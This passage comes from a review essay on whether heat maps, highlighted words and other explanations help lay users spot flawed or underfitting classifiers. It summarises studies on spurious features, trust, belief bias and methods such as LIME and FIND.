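To check whether a model relied on the flaw, the researchers added the flaw to clean pictures that the model had placed in other classes, and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that had the flaw in training. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every flaw and class. Step 1 of the argument is therefore certain in this study, but not for the underfitting review classifier.

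#### What the heat maps gave away

Before the study with people, the researchers measured by computer whether heat maps would warn anyone. Let E(m, x) be the heat map for model m and picture x, and let S be the visual similarity of two heat maps, where 1 means identical. Two of their measures compare a flawed model with a sound one:

- **Cause for concern** is S(E(flawed, clean), E(sound, clean)). It covers a user who has only clean pictures. A high value means that the flawed model's heat maps look normal, so despite its name, the user would see no cause for concern.
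- **False alarm** is S(E(sound, marked), E(flawed, marked)), where the marked pictures contain the tag, stripes or blur. A high value means that a sound model looks as if it relied on the flaw.

A further measure covers the easier case in which the user knows the flaw and has pictures that contain it. It compares the flawed model's heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the flaw. These are the results for SmoothGrad on dog breeds:

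| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The heat maps mark a tag fairly well if the picture contains one, but they largely miss a blur, which has no edges or distinct location that a person could point to. Knowing about the blur in advance doesn't help much if the map doesn't show it.

Adebayo and colleagues read the cause-for-concern values as a sign that heat maps can't reliably reveal a flaw that is missing from the picture. The values don't obviously support this. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two models' heat maps did differ on clean pictures. But this difference may be of little use, because someone with only one model can't see it, and someone with both would need to know how much the heat maps of two sound models differ.

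False alarms are the more worrying result. The researchers also compared the sound model's heat maps with the ideal map that marks only the tag. For SmoothGrad on dog breeds, the match was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the flawed model. A user who saw the tag highlighted could conclude that the model relied on it, and would reject a sound model almost as readily as a flawed one.

#### What people recommended

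The 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told half of the groups about possible spurious features and left the others to notice any themselves. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, one of two other types of explanation, or only the predictions.

One of the other types shows the training pictures whose removal would most change the model's error on the current picture. The other, TCAV, explains a model through concepts. Someone first collects pictures with and without a concept, such as a tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then measures how much a small move in that direction would raise the score for a class.

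The median recommendations were as follows:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the flawed model only when they saw concept-based explanations and knew about possible flaws beforehand. Even then, the median was 2, not 1.

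Even without a warning, explanations lowered people's ratings of the flawed model. The median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 with each type of explanation, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. For influential training pictures, the drop is weak evidence that people noticed the flaw, since the sound model also got a 3 and people may have become more doubtful in general. With heat maps and concepts, the sound model kept its 4, so these explanations made people more hesitant about the flawed model in particular, although nobody had told them what to look for.

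Adebayo and his co-authors still conclude that no method worked without a warning, because a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, is not a rejection. Whether that counts as failure depends on what happens after the rating. A hesitant tester may ask for further checks, in which case the explanation was useful, but a company that sells every model nobody vetoes would still sell the flawed one.

The drop may also be smaller than it looks. The medians here move in whole steps, so one can fall from 4 to 3 if a few people near the middle answer differently. Among people who had a warning but no explanations, the flawed model got a higher median than the sound one, 4 against 3. Nothing in the predictions explains why people would prefer the flawed model, which suggests that medians in this study can shift by a point for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

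Concept-based explanations succeeded, but TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for. When the researchers ran it on ordinary concepts, they couldn't tell the flawed model from a sound one. Someone who already suspects the tag can check it more directly, without an explanation, by adding it to a few pictures and seeing whether the predictions change, as the researchers did.

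### Bad heat maps next to good predictions

A model that relies on bad evidence usually makes bad predictions too, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the evidence or to the predictions. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) separated the two in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by showing heat maps of different quality next to the predictions of one good model.

They recruited 1,058 crowd workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. This suits lay users, because everyone has some skill at it and nobody is very good. Some workers guessed alone, some saw the model's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of three heat maps:

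- **Strong.** These maps explained the model that made the predictions. They mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
- **Spurious.** The researchers trained another model on photographs whose background grew brighter with the person's age. Its maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- **Random.** The researchers placed blobs near the edge of the picture without using any model.

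The workers had read a short guide to the maps and were instructed to consider them when guessing. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance in years between a worker's guess and the model's prediction.

Neither the spurious nor the random maps significantly lowered trust compared with predictions alone, even for photographs on which the model's prediction was poor. A moderate effect remains possible, since the confidence interval includes random maps moving guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, which would be a large change relative to the usual distance between the two.

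After the task, workers rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.37 for strong maps, 5.05 for spurious ones and 4.71 for random ones, so random blobs on the wall scored only slightly lower than real evidence from the face. But the question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and some workers may have given the random maps points because a blob on a wall is easy to see.

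Some workers did notice the problem. One described the spurious maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had done a poor job of finding the face but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it", and so completed step 3 but not step 4.

That worker also made the right choice. People who guessed alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the model's prediction were off by 8.4. Anyone who ignored the model because of its heat maps would probably have guessed worse. The experiment therefore tests how people react to bad evidence, and can't show whether they would detect a bad model. To test that, the researchers needed to show the spurious model's predictions alongside its maps.

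#### A model that stopped training early

In an appendix to the same study, Chu and his co-authors describe a weak version of the age model that is closer to underfitting. They skipped an earlier round of training on half a million faces and stopped the remaining training before the model had finished learning. The weak model's average error on test photographs was 6.86 years, compared with 5.24 for the strong model.

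The weak model's heat maps tended to mark the same features as the strong model's, but were often more diffuse. This fits the suspicion that a network whose training stops early has already learned to look at the obvious features. A worker shown one of these maps would see the eyes and mouth marked, which are sensible features for judging age, and would have little reason to reject the model. It is unknown whether anyone would reject it, because the researchers only showed these maps without predictions, to test whether they helped people guess.

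### Classifiers with visible mistakes

People distrust a bad classifier if they can see that it is wrong. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this online with 286 participants, who acted as social media administrators looking for offensive tweets.

The study used three classifiers. The best was a convolutional neural network with 97% accuracy. The researchers made the mediocre one from a simple model that gives each word a weight, by setting every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to -1. A severe insult then counted no more than a word that is only slightly more common in offensive tweets, and accuracy fell to 76%. The worst, with 3% accuracy, was the same network as the best but trained on reversed labels, so it called offensive tweets harmless and harmless tweets offensive.

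Each participant saw one classifier, either with four words highlighted in each tweet or with no highlights. The highlights were either faithful or random. To check how faithful they were, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. Its prediction matched the one for the full tweet at least 97% of the time with faithful highlights, and between 72% and 77% with random ones.

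Participants first labelled 15 tweets on their own. They then labelled 15 tweets with the classifier's help, supposedly "very similar" ones but in fact the same. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire on trust. The average scores were:

| Accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

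Trust rose with the classifier's accuracy. Every version of the worst classifier scored lower on trust than every version of the mediocre one, whatever highlights it showed. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that people can't be tricked by explanations into trusting a bad classifier.

But the participants hardly needed explanations to see that the classifier was bad. They had just labelled the 15 tweets as offensive or not, which in effect gave them a small test set, and the classifier contradicted them on nearly all of it. The highlighted words couldn't have helped them much anyway. A network trained on reversed labels probably relies on the same insults as the original but predicts the opposite label, so the highlighted words would be relevant even though the predictions were absurd.

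#### The mediocre classifier

The 76% classifier is more relevant to underfitting, because its crude weights reduce its accuracy on tweets of the same kind as those it was trained on, roughly as underfitting would.

Trust in the mediocre classifier was 2.6 with and without faithful highlights, but trust in the best classifier fell from 3.0 to 2.7 when they were shown. The highlights therefore reduced the gap between the two from 0.4 points to 0.1. If the change is real, the explanations made it harder to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. But each group had only about 32 people, so the change could easily be noise.

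Random highlights reduced trust in the mediocre classifier to 2.2, significantly below the other two versions. When participants had made the same mistake as the classifier while labelling the tweets alone, they corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful highlights and 5% with none. So people can notice nonsensical evidence and rely on a classifier less because of it, as step 4 requires, at least when they have also seen it make three or four mistakes. But the random highlights were fake, and the mediocre classifier's real evidence looked fine to people.

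Faithful highlights sometimes led people to accept the best classifier's mistakes. When it mislabelled a tweet that a participant had labelled correctly, the participant switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights and 6% of the time without any. The classifier made about one mistake per set of 15 tweets, so these figures may come from about 11 people in one group and two in the other. Papenmeier and her co-authors call this measure ambiguous.

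Labelling first is useful in its own right, but 15 examples are too few to detect mild underfitting reliably. Suppose a shop's staff label 15 reviews and reject any classifier that gets three or more wrong. They would reject a classifier with 81% accuracy about 56% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy about 18% of the time.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have moved from heat maps to models that treat people unfairly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) is the most encouraging for step 4. In it, people without expertise used five explanation tools, including LIME, on biased models. The better they understood a model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed its bias.

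This makes sense if people's reactions depend mainly on the type of flaw. People can recognise and object to unfair treatment without knowing how a model works, much as they can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An underfitting model shows them nothing comparable. The study also found that trust rose when people perceived less bias, and that either a different display design or a fairer model could reduce perceived bias, so a seller could regain trust by changing the display without fixing the model.

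*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether crowd workers would notice that a model was discriminatory or be persuaded that it was fair and useful. Some saw a basic explanation of the model, others also saw statistics on its accuracy, and a last group saw even more material. The researchers conclude that the extra material creates unjustified support, but with only 27 or 28 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

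Accuracy statistics are the simplest way to expose an underfitting model. But a high score can hide discrimination, as it hid the fault in the newsgroup classifier.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, some of the Blackjack players used an inaccurate model. The models in this study identify concepts in the input and base their predictions on them, and users could correct the concepts. Once players did so, they agreed with the model significantly more often, whichever model they had. For players with the inaccurate model, this also led to more correct answers. Players with better models agreed more without getting more answers right, which the researchers regard as a risk of over-trust. The researchers suspect that lay users follow a model when they are unsure themselves.

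The skin-disease experts also agreed with the model too often. Without the option to correct concepts, they agreed with 81% of its predictions, 11 percentage points above its accuracy.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) again uses huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier. People had to predict the classifier's output on pictures it got right half the time, so they couldn't do well simply by recognising the animals. These predictions are easier to score than trust, but they don't show whether anyone would refuse to use the model. The work also found that uninformative explanations made people worse at such predictions than no explanations at all, so bad heat maps can do harm even when, as in the age-guessing study, they don't change how much people trust a model.

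The older results on heat maps may not apply to current systems, because they depend on particular methods and on image networks from before 2022. The tendency to judge a model by its answers is probably more durable. It appeared in tasks with dogs, faces and tweets, among both students and crowd workers, and the Blackjack players' readiness to follow a model is consistent with it. The 2025 results on unfair models qualify this finding by showing that explanations can lower trust when people recognise the flaw. None of these newer studies gave lay users a single underfitting model and asked whether they would use it.

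## Why unreasonable evidence is hard to notice

Some testers recommended the dog-breed classifier for sale even though its heat maps highlighted the backgrounds. The explanations showed that the model relied on the wrong features, but these testers missed or excused the problem. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several reasons why this happens. Most of their experiments used sound models, invented explanations or no model at all, so applying the results to a weak model requires a further inference.

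### Judging the answer instead of the reasons

People can judge an argument quickly by looking at its conclusion. If the conclusion seems right, they may assume the reasons are too. The testers in the defect studies mostly relied on predictions, which fits this idea, but those studies didn't measure how closely the testers checked the reasons.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Critical or Compliant?*, using explanations in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and paired each with two verdicts, one that matched the benchmark's label and one that didn't, to make 800 items. They left the reasoning sound in some items and damaged it in others by omitting an important step, making the reasoning contradict itself, or adding a hallucinated detail that was in neither the picture nor the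 text.

Each of 800 crowd workers saw one item and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
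| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the verdict usually trusted the system (correlation 0.82). Those who trusted it were less likely to report an error, though this correlation was weaker (-0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, even when the reasoning is flawed.

The table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Contradictions and hallucinations lowered trust by about a point, and even omissions lowered it significantly. The correlation of 0.82 is also less striking than it looks, because the same person gave both ratings one after the other, and someone who likes AI would probably rate both highly. Nor does it show whether people overlooked errors because they agreed with the verdict, or disagreed with the verdict because they had found an error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that agreement reduces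 attention.

Among people who saw damaged reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, almost the same as people who saw sound reasoning. This suggests that the main difficulty is noticing the error, and that people usually trust less once they do. But sceptical people may both report more errors and trust less, so noticing the error may not have caused the whole difference.

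#### Why omissions were the hardest to find

The figure of 39.4% for omissions is probably too generous, because some people report an error in any reasoning they see. If F is the share who report an error in sound reasoning and D the share who report one in damaged reasoning, the share who really noticed the damage is roughly

(D − F) / (1 − F)

This gives 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for hallucinations.

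A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to notice an omission, they have to know what should be there. People also leave out obvious steps in ordinary conversation, so readers may assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention. Six AI models given the same task also had more trouble with omissions, finding between 30% and 68% of them, compared with between 70% and 94% of the contradictions.

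Underfitting is similar to an omission, since highlighting can't show a phrase that the classifier has failed to learn. An unlearned phrase may be even harder to notice than a missing step in an argument, because most words in a review are unmarked even when the classifier is good. This is an inference from a study of moral judgements with deliberately damaged reasoning, in which nobody judged a weak model.

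A habit of judging the answer also can't easily explain why crowd workers failed to pick out the underfitting review classifier. Both classifiers predicted the same class for every review, so workers had no reason to prefer either one based on its answers. The habit would explain the result only if workers completely ignored the evidence they were asked to compare.

### Belief bias

In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable rather than logical. González and colleagues give an example with two arguments. In one, all cats are animals and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly. The other replaces cats with birds. Both are logically valid, but people are more likely to call the one about birds invalid because they know that birds fly.

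González and colleagues argue that this bias affects experiments on explanations, especially with crowd workers. Time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe, and crowd workers earn more per hour if they answer quickly.

Their experiment on predicting a model's answers provides some evidence from a weak model. Crowd workers predicting the rule-following model's answers without highlighting chose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, although the model was right only about 15% of the time. Another group, predicting the good model's answers, chose the correct answer 46% of the time. People therefore answered much the same way whichever model they saw.

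But prior beliefs can also expose a weak model. In a further task, 48 crowd workers saw the words that mattered to two models, side by side, and chose the model that would perform better in practice. They chose correctly this often:

| Models | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good and rule-following | 89% | 95% |
| Good and mediocre | 85% | 52% |

The rule-following model marks words that plainly don't answer the question, so people who rely on their beliefs choose correctly. González and colleagues suggest that the second comparison is harder because both models roughly match human beliefs, so workers have to think more analytically.

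This can't be the whole explanation, since workers chose correctly 85% of the time when shown plain-gradient explanations of the same two models. The mediocre model differed from the good one in ways lay users could see, but only one of the two methods showed the difference. Each percentage is based on about 360 answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. But if the workers were evenly divided, only 12 people contributed to each percentage, and a few unusual ones could have shifted it.

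The mediocre model is also only roughly equivalent to an underfitting one. It is a smaller, compressed version of BERT, so its gradients may have looked different because of its architecture, as with the two image networks in the *Grad-CAM* study. It was also further behind the good model than the underfitting review classifier was.

### Reasons that persuade by being there

People may also trust a prediction more merely because it comes with something that looks like a reason. Lai and Tan (2019) tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, using hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people paid to invent them. Their classifier told the two apart with 87% accuracy. Crowd workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

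Workers who had help saw the classifier's prediction, either alone or with ten highlighted words. The highlighted words were either those with the greatest weight in the classifier or words chosen at random. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of predictions that workers followed. Trust was 78.7% with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, both significantly higher than with the prediction alone.

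It is possible to estimate how much of the increase came from merely having highlights. Let a be the share of correct predictions that workers followed, and b the share of wrong ones. Workers who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time, so

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.619

Workers' trust without highlights was 0.87a + 0.13b, where a is the share of correct predictions they followed and b is the share of wrong ones they followed. Lai and Tan report that workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, so a is larger than b, and trust without highlights can't have been higher than about 66%. Random highlights therefore raised trust by at least seven percentage points, and highlighting the right words added only about five more.

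Stating an accuracy no better than chance had a similar effect. Workers followed the predictions significantly more often when they read that the classifier was about 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. Random guessing would be just as accurate with two equally common classes. The increase disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times.

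The model in this experiment wasn't weak, and workers did better the more they trusted it. The experiment shows that meaningless marks can increase trust, but not that they can keep people from rejecting a bad classifier.

Other studies found no such increase. Random highlights lowered trust in the mediocre classifier of offensive tweets, and random heat maps made no significant difference to people who were guessing ages. This may be because people can tell for themselves whether a tweet is offensive and which words make it so. But they are no better than chance at recognising invented hotel reviews, so they can't easily tell when a highlighted word is irrelevant. If so, random marks should be most persuasive on the tasks people find hardest to judge. Product reviews are closer to tweets in this respect, because most readers know what praise and complaints sound like.

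#### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, did the classic research on empty reasons. In one experiment, researchers asked people at a photocopier if they could go first. Some gave no reason, some gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, and some said they were in a rush. The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. Silicon Canals gives these figures for how many of the 120 people agreed:

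| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

When the favour was small, an empty reason worked as well as a real one, but when it was large, an empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. One popular account, quoted in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), says that both kinds of reason made people more than 50% more likely to agree, which is true only of small favours.

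The experiment did not involve AI, and its six groups had only about 20 people each on average. If the pattern also holds for AI explanations, empty explanations should be most persuasive when a wrong decision has minor consequences. A crowd worker who picks the wrong classifier loses almost nothing, but a shop that buys it might lose a lot of money, so online experiments might overstate the problem for people who face the consequences of their choice.

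Research on AI systems that give advice suggests something similar. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for practical tasks. They report that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduce reliance on incorrect ones. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

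This cause matters mainly when people judge a single model. When they compare two, both come with highlighted words, so neither has an advantage.

### Longer lists

The number of reasons in an explanation can also influence people. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes an experiment on everyday explanations by Zemla and colleagues (2017). One question was why China's population wasn't decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some people read that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt, others read that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine, and others read both explanations. People preferred the combined explanations, perhaps because each additional cause makes the outcome seem more fully explained.

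This preference is sensible when every reason is true and relevant, but it could mislead someone comparing two classifiers. Suppose a review says, "Bought this in May. It stopped working after a week." A good classifier might base its prediction almost entirely on "stopped working". An underfitting one that hasn't learned the phrase might add up small contributions from "bought", "stopped", "after" and "week". Its list of reasons is longer, and each word is in the review, so a reader could think that it considered the text more carefully.

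It isn't known whether underfitting classifiers generally behave this way. The underfitting classifier in the 2019 experiment needed larger decision trees than the good one, which is consistent with a model that adds up many weak cues. Participants also preferred explanations with more evidence, but this preference can't explain why methods that usually filled all three places in the display failed.

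People don't always want more reasons, either. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that a satisfying explanation is about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year, with either one detail or three, and rated from 1 to 9 how complex a satisfying explanation would be. The average was 5.59 for events with three details and 4.95 for events with one. Three further studies also supported the idea. In these, people wrote explanations, judged them, or read about events that were complex in a different way.

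If people apply the same standard to classifiers, they should expect a long list for a review that mentions several good and bad points, and accept a short one for a single line of praise. A weak model that gives long lists would then have its biggest advantage on mixed reviews, where underfitting is also likely to matter most. No study has tested this prediction with a weak model.

### Meaning that readers supply

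A reader who sees "two days" marked in the coffee grinder review may think of quick delivery and assume that is why the words counted. But the classifier may only have learned that "days" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and it might count the same words in favour of a grinder that broke after two days.

Schuff and Jacovi measured something close to this. Fifty crowd workers each read 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded lighter or darker red. The shading supposedly showed how important each word was to a model that recognised positive and negative reviews, but the researchers had chosen it at random. Workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

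The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly understood the display. But strongly positive or negative words tended to get higher ratings than the shading alone would explain. Schuff and Jacovi think people partly replaced the hard question of what influenced the model with the easier one of what would influence them.

One worker's comment shows how this could hide a weak model. The worker gave only 3 to a full stop that the display marked in red, because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. They doubted the mark when they should have doubted the model, since a full stop is a bad reason to call a review positive.

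But the evidence for this effect is mixed. A later study with 60 new participants used shading from Integrated Gradients on a real sentiment model, and the effect of positive and negative words was no longer significant. This may be because a real model gives most weight to such words, which makes it hard to separate the reader's own view of a word's importance from the model's weighting. The effect of word length appeared in all three studies, including one in German on fact-checking.

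Readers may also misunderstand what the highlighting is for. As Schuff and Jacovi note, people highlight text for many reasons, such as to summarise it, memorise part of it, or point out something surprising. Someone who takes the highlighting as a summary might accept "the box had a dent" because the review does say that, even though it makes no sense as a reason to call the review positive.

None of these experiments included a weak model or had participants judge whether a model was good. They show that people add their own judgement to the highlighting, but not that this makes them accept a bad classifier.

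### Not knowing what a good model would mark

A reader who notices odd evidence still needs to know how odd a good model's evidence usually looks. González and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe how the worse model would fail. When workers used Integrated Gradients to compare the good and mediocre models, about half of their comments said the highlighted words were irrelevant. With the plain gradient, about 15% did.

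So workers complained about the evidence most often in the condition where they chose correctly only 52% of the time. Since they picked the wrong model in almost half of the comparisons, many of these complaints were probably about the good model. The workers easily noticed words that seemed irrelevant, but this didn't help them, because both models marked such words.

A simple calculation shows how little an odd explanation may be worth. Suppose half of a good model's explanations look odd, and 60% of a weak model's do. If a user thinks a model is equally likely to be good or weak and then sees one odd explanation, the probability that it is weak rises only to

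0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

If only 10% of the good model's explanations looked odd, the probability would rise to about 86%. The user therefore needs to know both percentages, but a lay user who has never seen a good model's explanations knows neither.

González and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients may describe the models' reasoning more faithfully, even though lay users found the words it highlighted irrelevant. If so, an engineer might learn more from those words than a crowd worker does. This would be a problem for the whole argument, because more faithful explanations at step 2 could make step 3 harder.

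People adjust their standards as they see more examples. In the first study by Schuff and Jacovi, ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, and workers wrote that they judged each shade by comparing it with the others. But this teaches them what is normal for the explanations they see, so someone who sees only a weak model would get used to its evidence.

This cause has the most direct evidence from a weak model, although that evidence comes from only one pair of models and a few dozen people. The same cause could also apply to the 2019 experiment, where the odd marks for the kitchen tongs most likely came from the well-trained classifier.

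### What the marks draw attention away from

Extra material can also distract users from an error. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive overload, or having more information than one can process, among the problems of current explanation methods. Three highlighted fragments are unlikely to overload anyone, but even a little highlighting could affect which parts of a text people read.

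Response times in the prediction experiment by González and colleagues suggest that workers may have looked only at the highlighted words and skipped much of the rest. Crowd workers predicted the answers of the good and the rule-following model, each with ordinary passages and with passages that contained a misleading extra sentence. In three of these four conditions, workers with Integrated Gradients highlighting took at most about half as long per question as those without highlighting. With the rule-following model and ordinary passages, for example, the average fell from 33.9 to 16.8 seconds.

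In that task, skipping the unmarked words was efficient because the marked words often revealed the model's answer. It would be a poor strategy for finding an underfitting classifier, whose main fault is that it doesn't use words it should. The plain gradient saved time in only one of the four conditions, so highlighting doesn't always have this effect.

The way an explanation sounds may also distract people. Park and colleagues varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using phrases such as "possibly" or "without doubt". Workers reported an error in 50.4% of cases with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, since the average for the three kinds of damage alone would be about 58%, so some of the drop could be people raising fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues report that the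 drop was most pronounced for omissions, which suggests that confident wording hides some real errors.

This result doesn't directly apply to the older methods that highlight words, because highlighted words have no tone. It matters more for current systems, which often explain their outputs in fluent sentences.

### Whether there was anything to notice

A simpler explanation for the failure with the underfitting review classifier is that the two classifiers may have marked such similar words that people had no difference to notice.

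The low agreement between workers fits this explanation well. If workers had shared a strong preference, such as one for longer lists or more emotional words, they would have agreed more often, unless the two sets of marks rarely differed in length or emotional content. In that case, too, the two sets would have looked alike.

But the models may have differed even though their evidence looked similar. A difference can be visible with one method and invisible with another, as with the 85% and 52% from González and colleagues. In the review experiment, several quite different methods failed, which makes it more likely that the classifiers really relied on similar words. Still, all the methods may have missed the same difference, for example because none showed participants what the classifiers had ignored.

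The simpler explanation doesn't work for the dog-breed classifier, because most testers found its heat maps unexpected and some still recommended it. The psychological causes are more plausible here, especially that testers relied on the model's answers and had no standard for what a good model would highlight. So unreasonable evidence is probably hard to act on in some cases, but the underfitting classifier may never have produced much of it.

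Four observations would help to decide between the two explanations for the reviews:

| Observation | If the evidence hardly differed | If people missed a visible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two classifiers' marks on the same review | High | Low on many reviews |
| Workers' choices on the reviews with the least overlap | Better than on other reviews | No better than on other reviews |
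| A program trained to tell which classifier made the marks | Little better than guessing | Clearly better than guessing |
| Workers' choices between the good classifier's marks and random words | Clear preference for the real marks | Little or no preference |

The first observation isn't enough alone. If one classifier marks "works" and the other marks "perfectly", the overlap is zero, but the words are equally sensible. The program could also succeed because of differences that mean nothing to a lay user, such as one classifier marking slightly more commas. Someone would have to check whether the differences the program used made one classifier's evidence less reasonable.

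The last observation is the only one that needs new participants, and it tests people's ability most directly. In the 2019 experiment, the random baselines showed random marks for both classifiers, so no worker had to choose between random marks and real evidence. If workers couldn't tell the two apart, they would have had little chance of finding the underfitting classifier, even if its evidence was clearly worse. If they could, inattention and misunderstanding would be much less likely to explain the failure.

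## What helps lay users find a weak model

The crowd workers who couldn't pick out the underfitting review classifier could still work out a prediction from three highlighted words. Lay users know something useful about words, but asking them to judge a whole model may be a poor way to use that knowledge. So some researchers have asked people a smaller question, taught them what to look for, or given them something to check.

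### Deleting irrelevant words

Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers LIME explanations from the worse of their two newsgroup classifiers and asked which words it should stop using. Each worker saw explanations for ten messages, with ten words per explanation. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the words the workers marked.

Ten workers each cleaned the original classifier, producing ten new ones. Five workers then cleaned each of these, making 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes.

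The workers knew nothing about the web pages used as a test, but the classifiers they cleaned did much better on those pages than the original, which scored 57.3%. Results were better when submodular pick chose the messages than when they were chosen at random, and workers also removed more words, 200 on average compared with 157. They largely agreed on which words to remove, with 174 of the 200 chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

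This task is easier than judging a model because workers don't need a standard for what a good model would mark. They only have to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. They don't have to decide how many such words are too many, or whether to distrust the classifier because of them.

But for the same reason, the study doesn't show that workers recognised a weak model. People who are asked to delete words will probably delete some from a good classifier too, and the study didn't include one. Deleting words also can't repair an underfitting model, which needs to learn more phrases. And someone has to retrain the classifier, which a shop that bought a finished product usually can't do.

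### Switching off parts of the network

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people about the patterns a network had learned rather than about its individual predictions. They used the same kind of convolutional network as the 2019 experiment, but with 30 filters instead of 150. For each filter, they showed people a word cloud of the fragments it had selected from the training texts, with higher-scoring fragments in larger type.

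Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suited, if any. They didn't see how the network used the filter. In the main experiments, the researchers compared the majority answer with the class that the filter actually supported, and disabled the filter if the two differed. The network then computes its probabilities as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f contains the 30 filter values, W their weights for each class, and b a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q is a table of ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with W entry by entry, so replacing a filter's column in Q with zeros removes its influence. Finally, the researchers retrained the remaining weights on the original data.

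Workers aren't shown a prediction here, so they can't simply approve one that looks plausible. For example, some workers thought one word cloud from a classifier of restaurant reviews looked positive, but the network used that filter as evidence for a negative review. Comparing the workers' answers with how the network used the filter revealed the fault, so no worker had to notice it.

#### Whether the ratings were any good

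To check that workers could judge the clouds, the researchers trained networks on very little data: 500 restaurant reviews for one task and 100 product reviews for another. They ranked the filters by the workers' answers and disabled a third of them at a time. These are the average macro-F1 scores over three networks per task:

| Filters disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
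| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Best-rated third | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle third | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Worst-rated third | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Removing the filters that workers liked best lowered scores the most, while removing those they liked least hardly lowered them. So lay users can tell which parts of a poorly trained network are useful, even without a planted fault. The small gain for restaurant reviews in the last row is less certain, because scores varied by more than that between the three networks.

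This result is encouraging for detecting ordinary bad training, but it isn't a test of underfitting. The researchers attribute the bad filters to overfitting, meaning the networks had learned accidental details of their few training texts. An underfitting network might have filters full of "great" and "terrible", which workers would have no reason to object to.

#### Better results on new data

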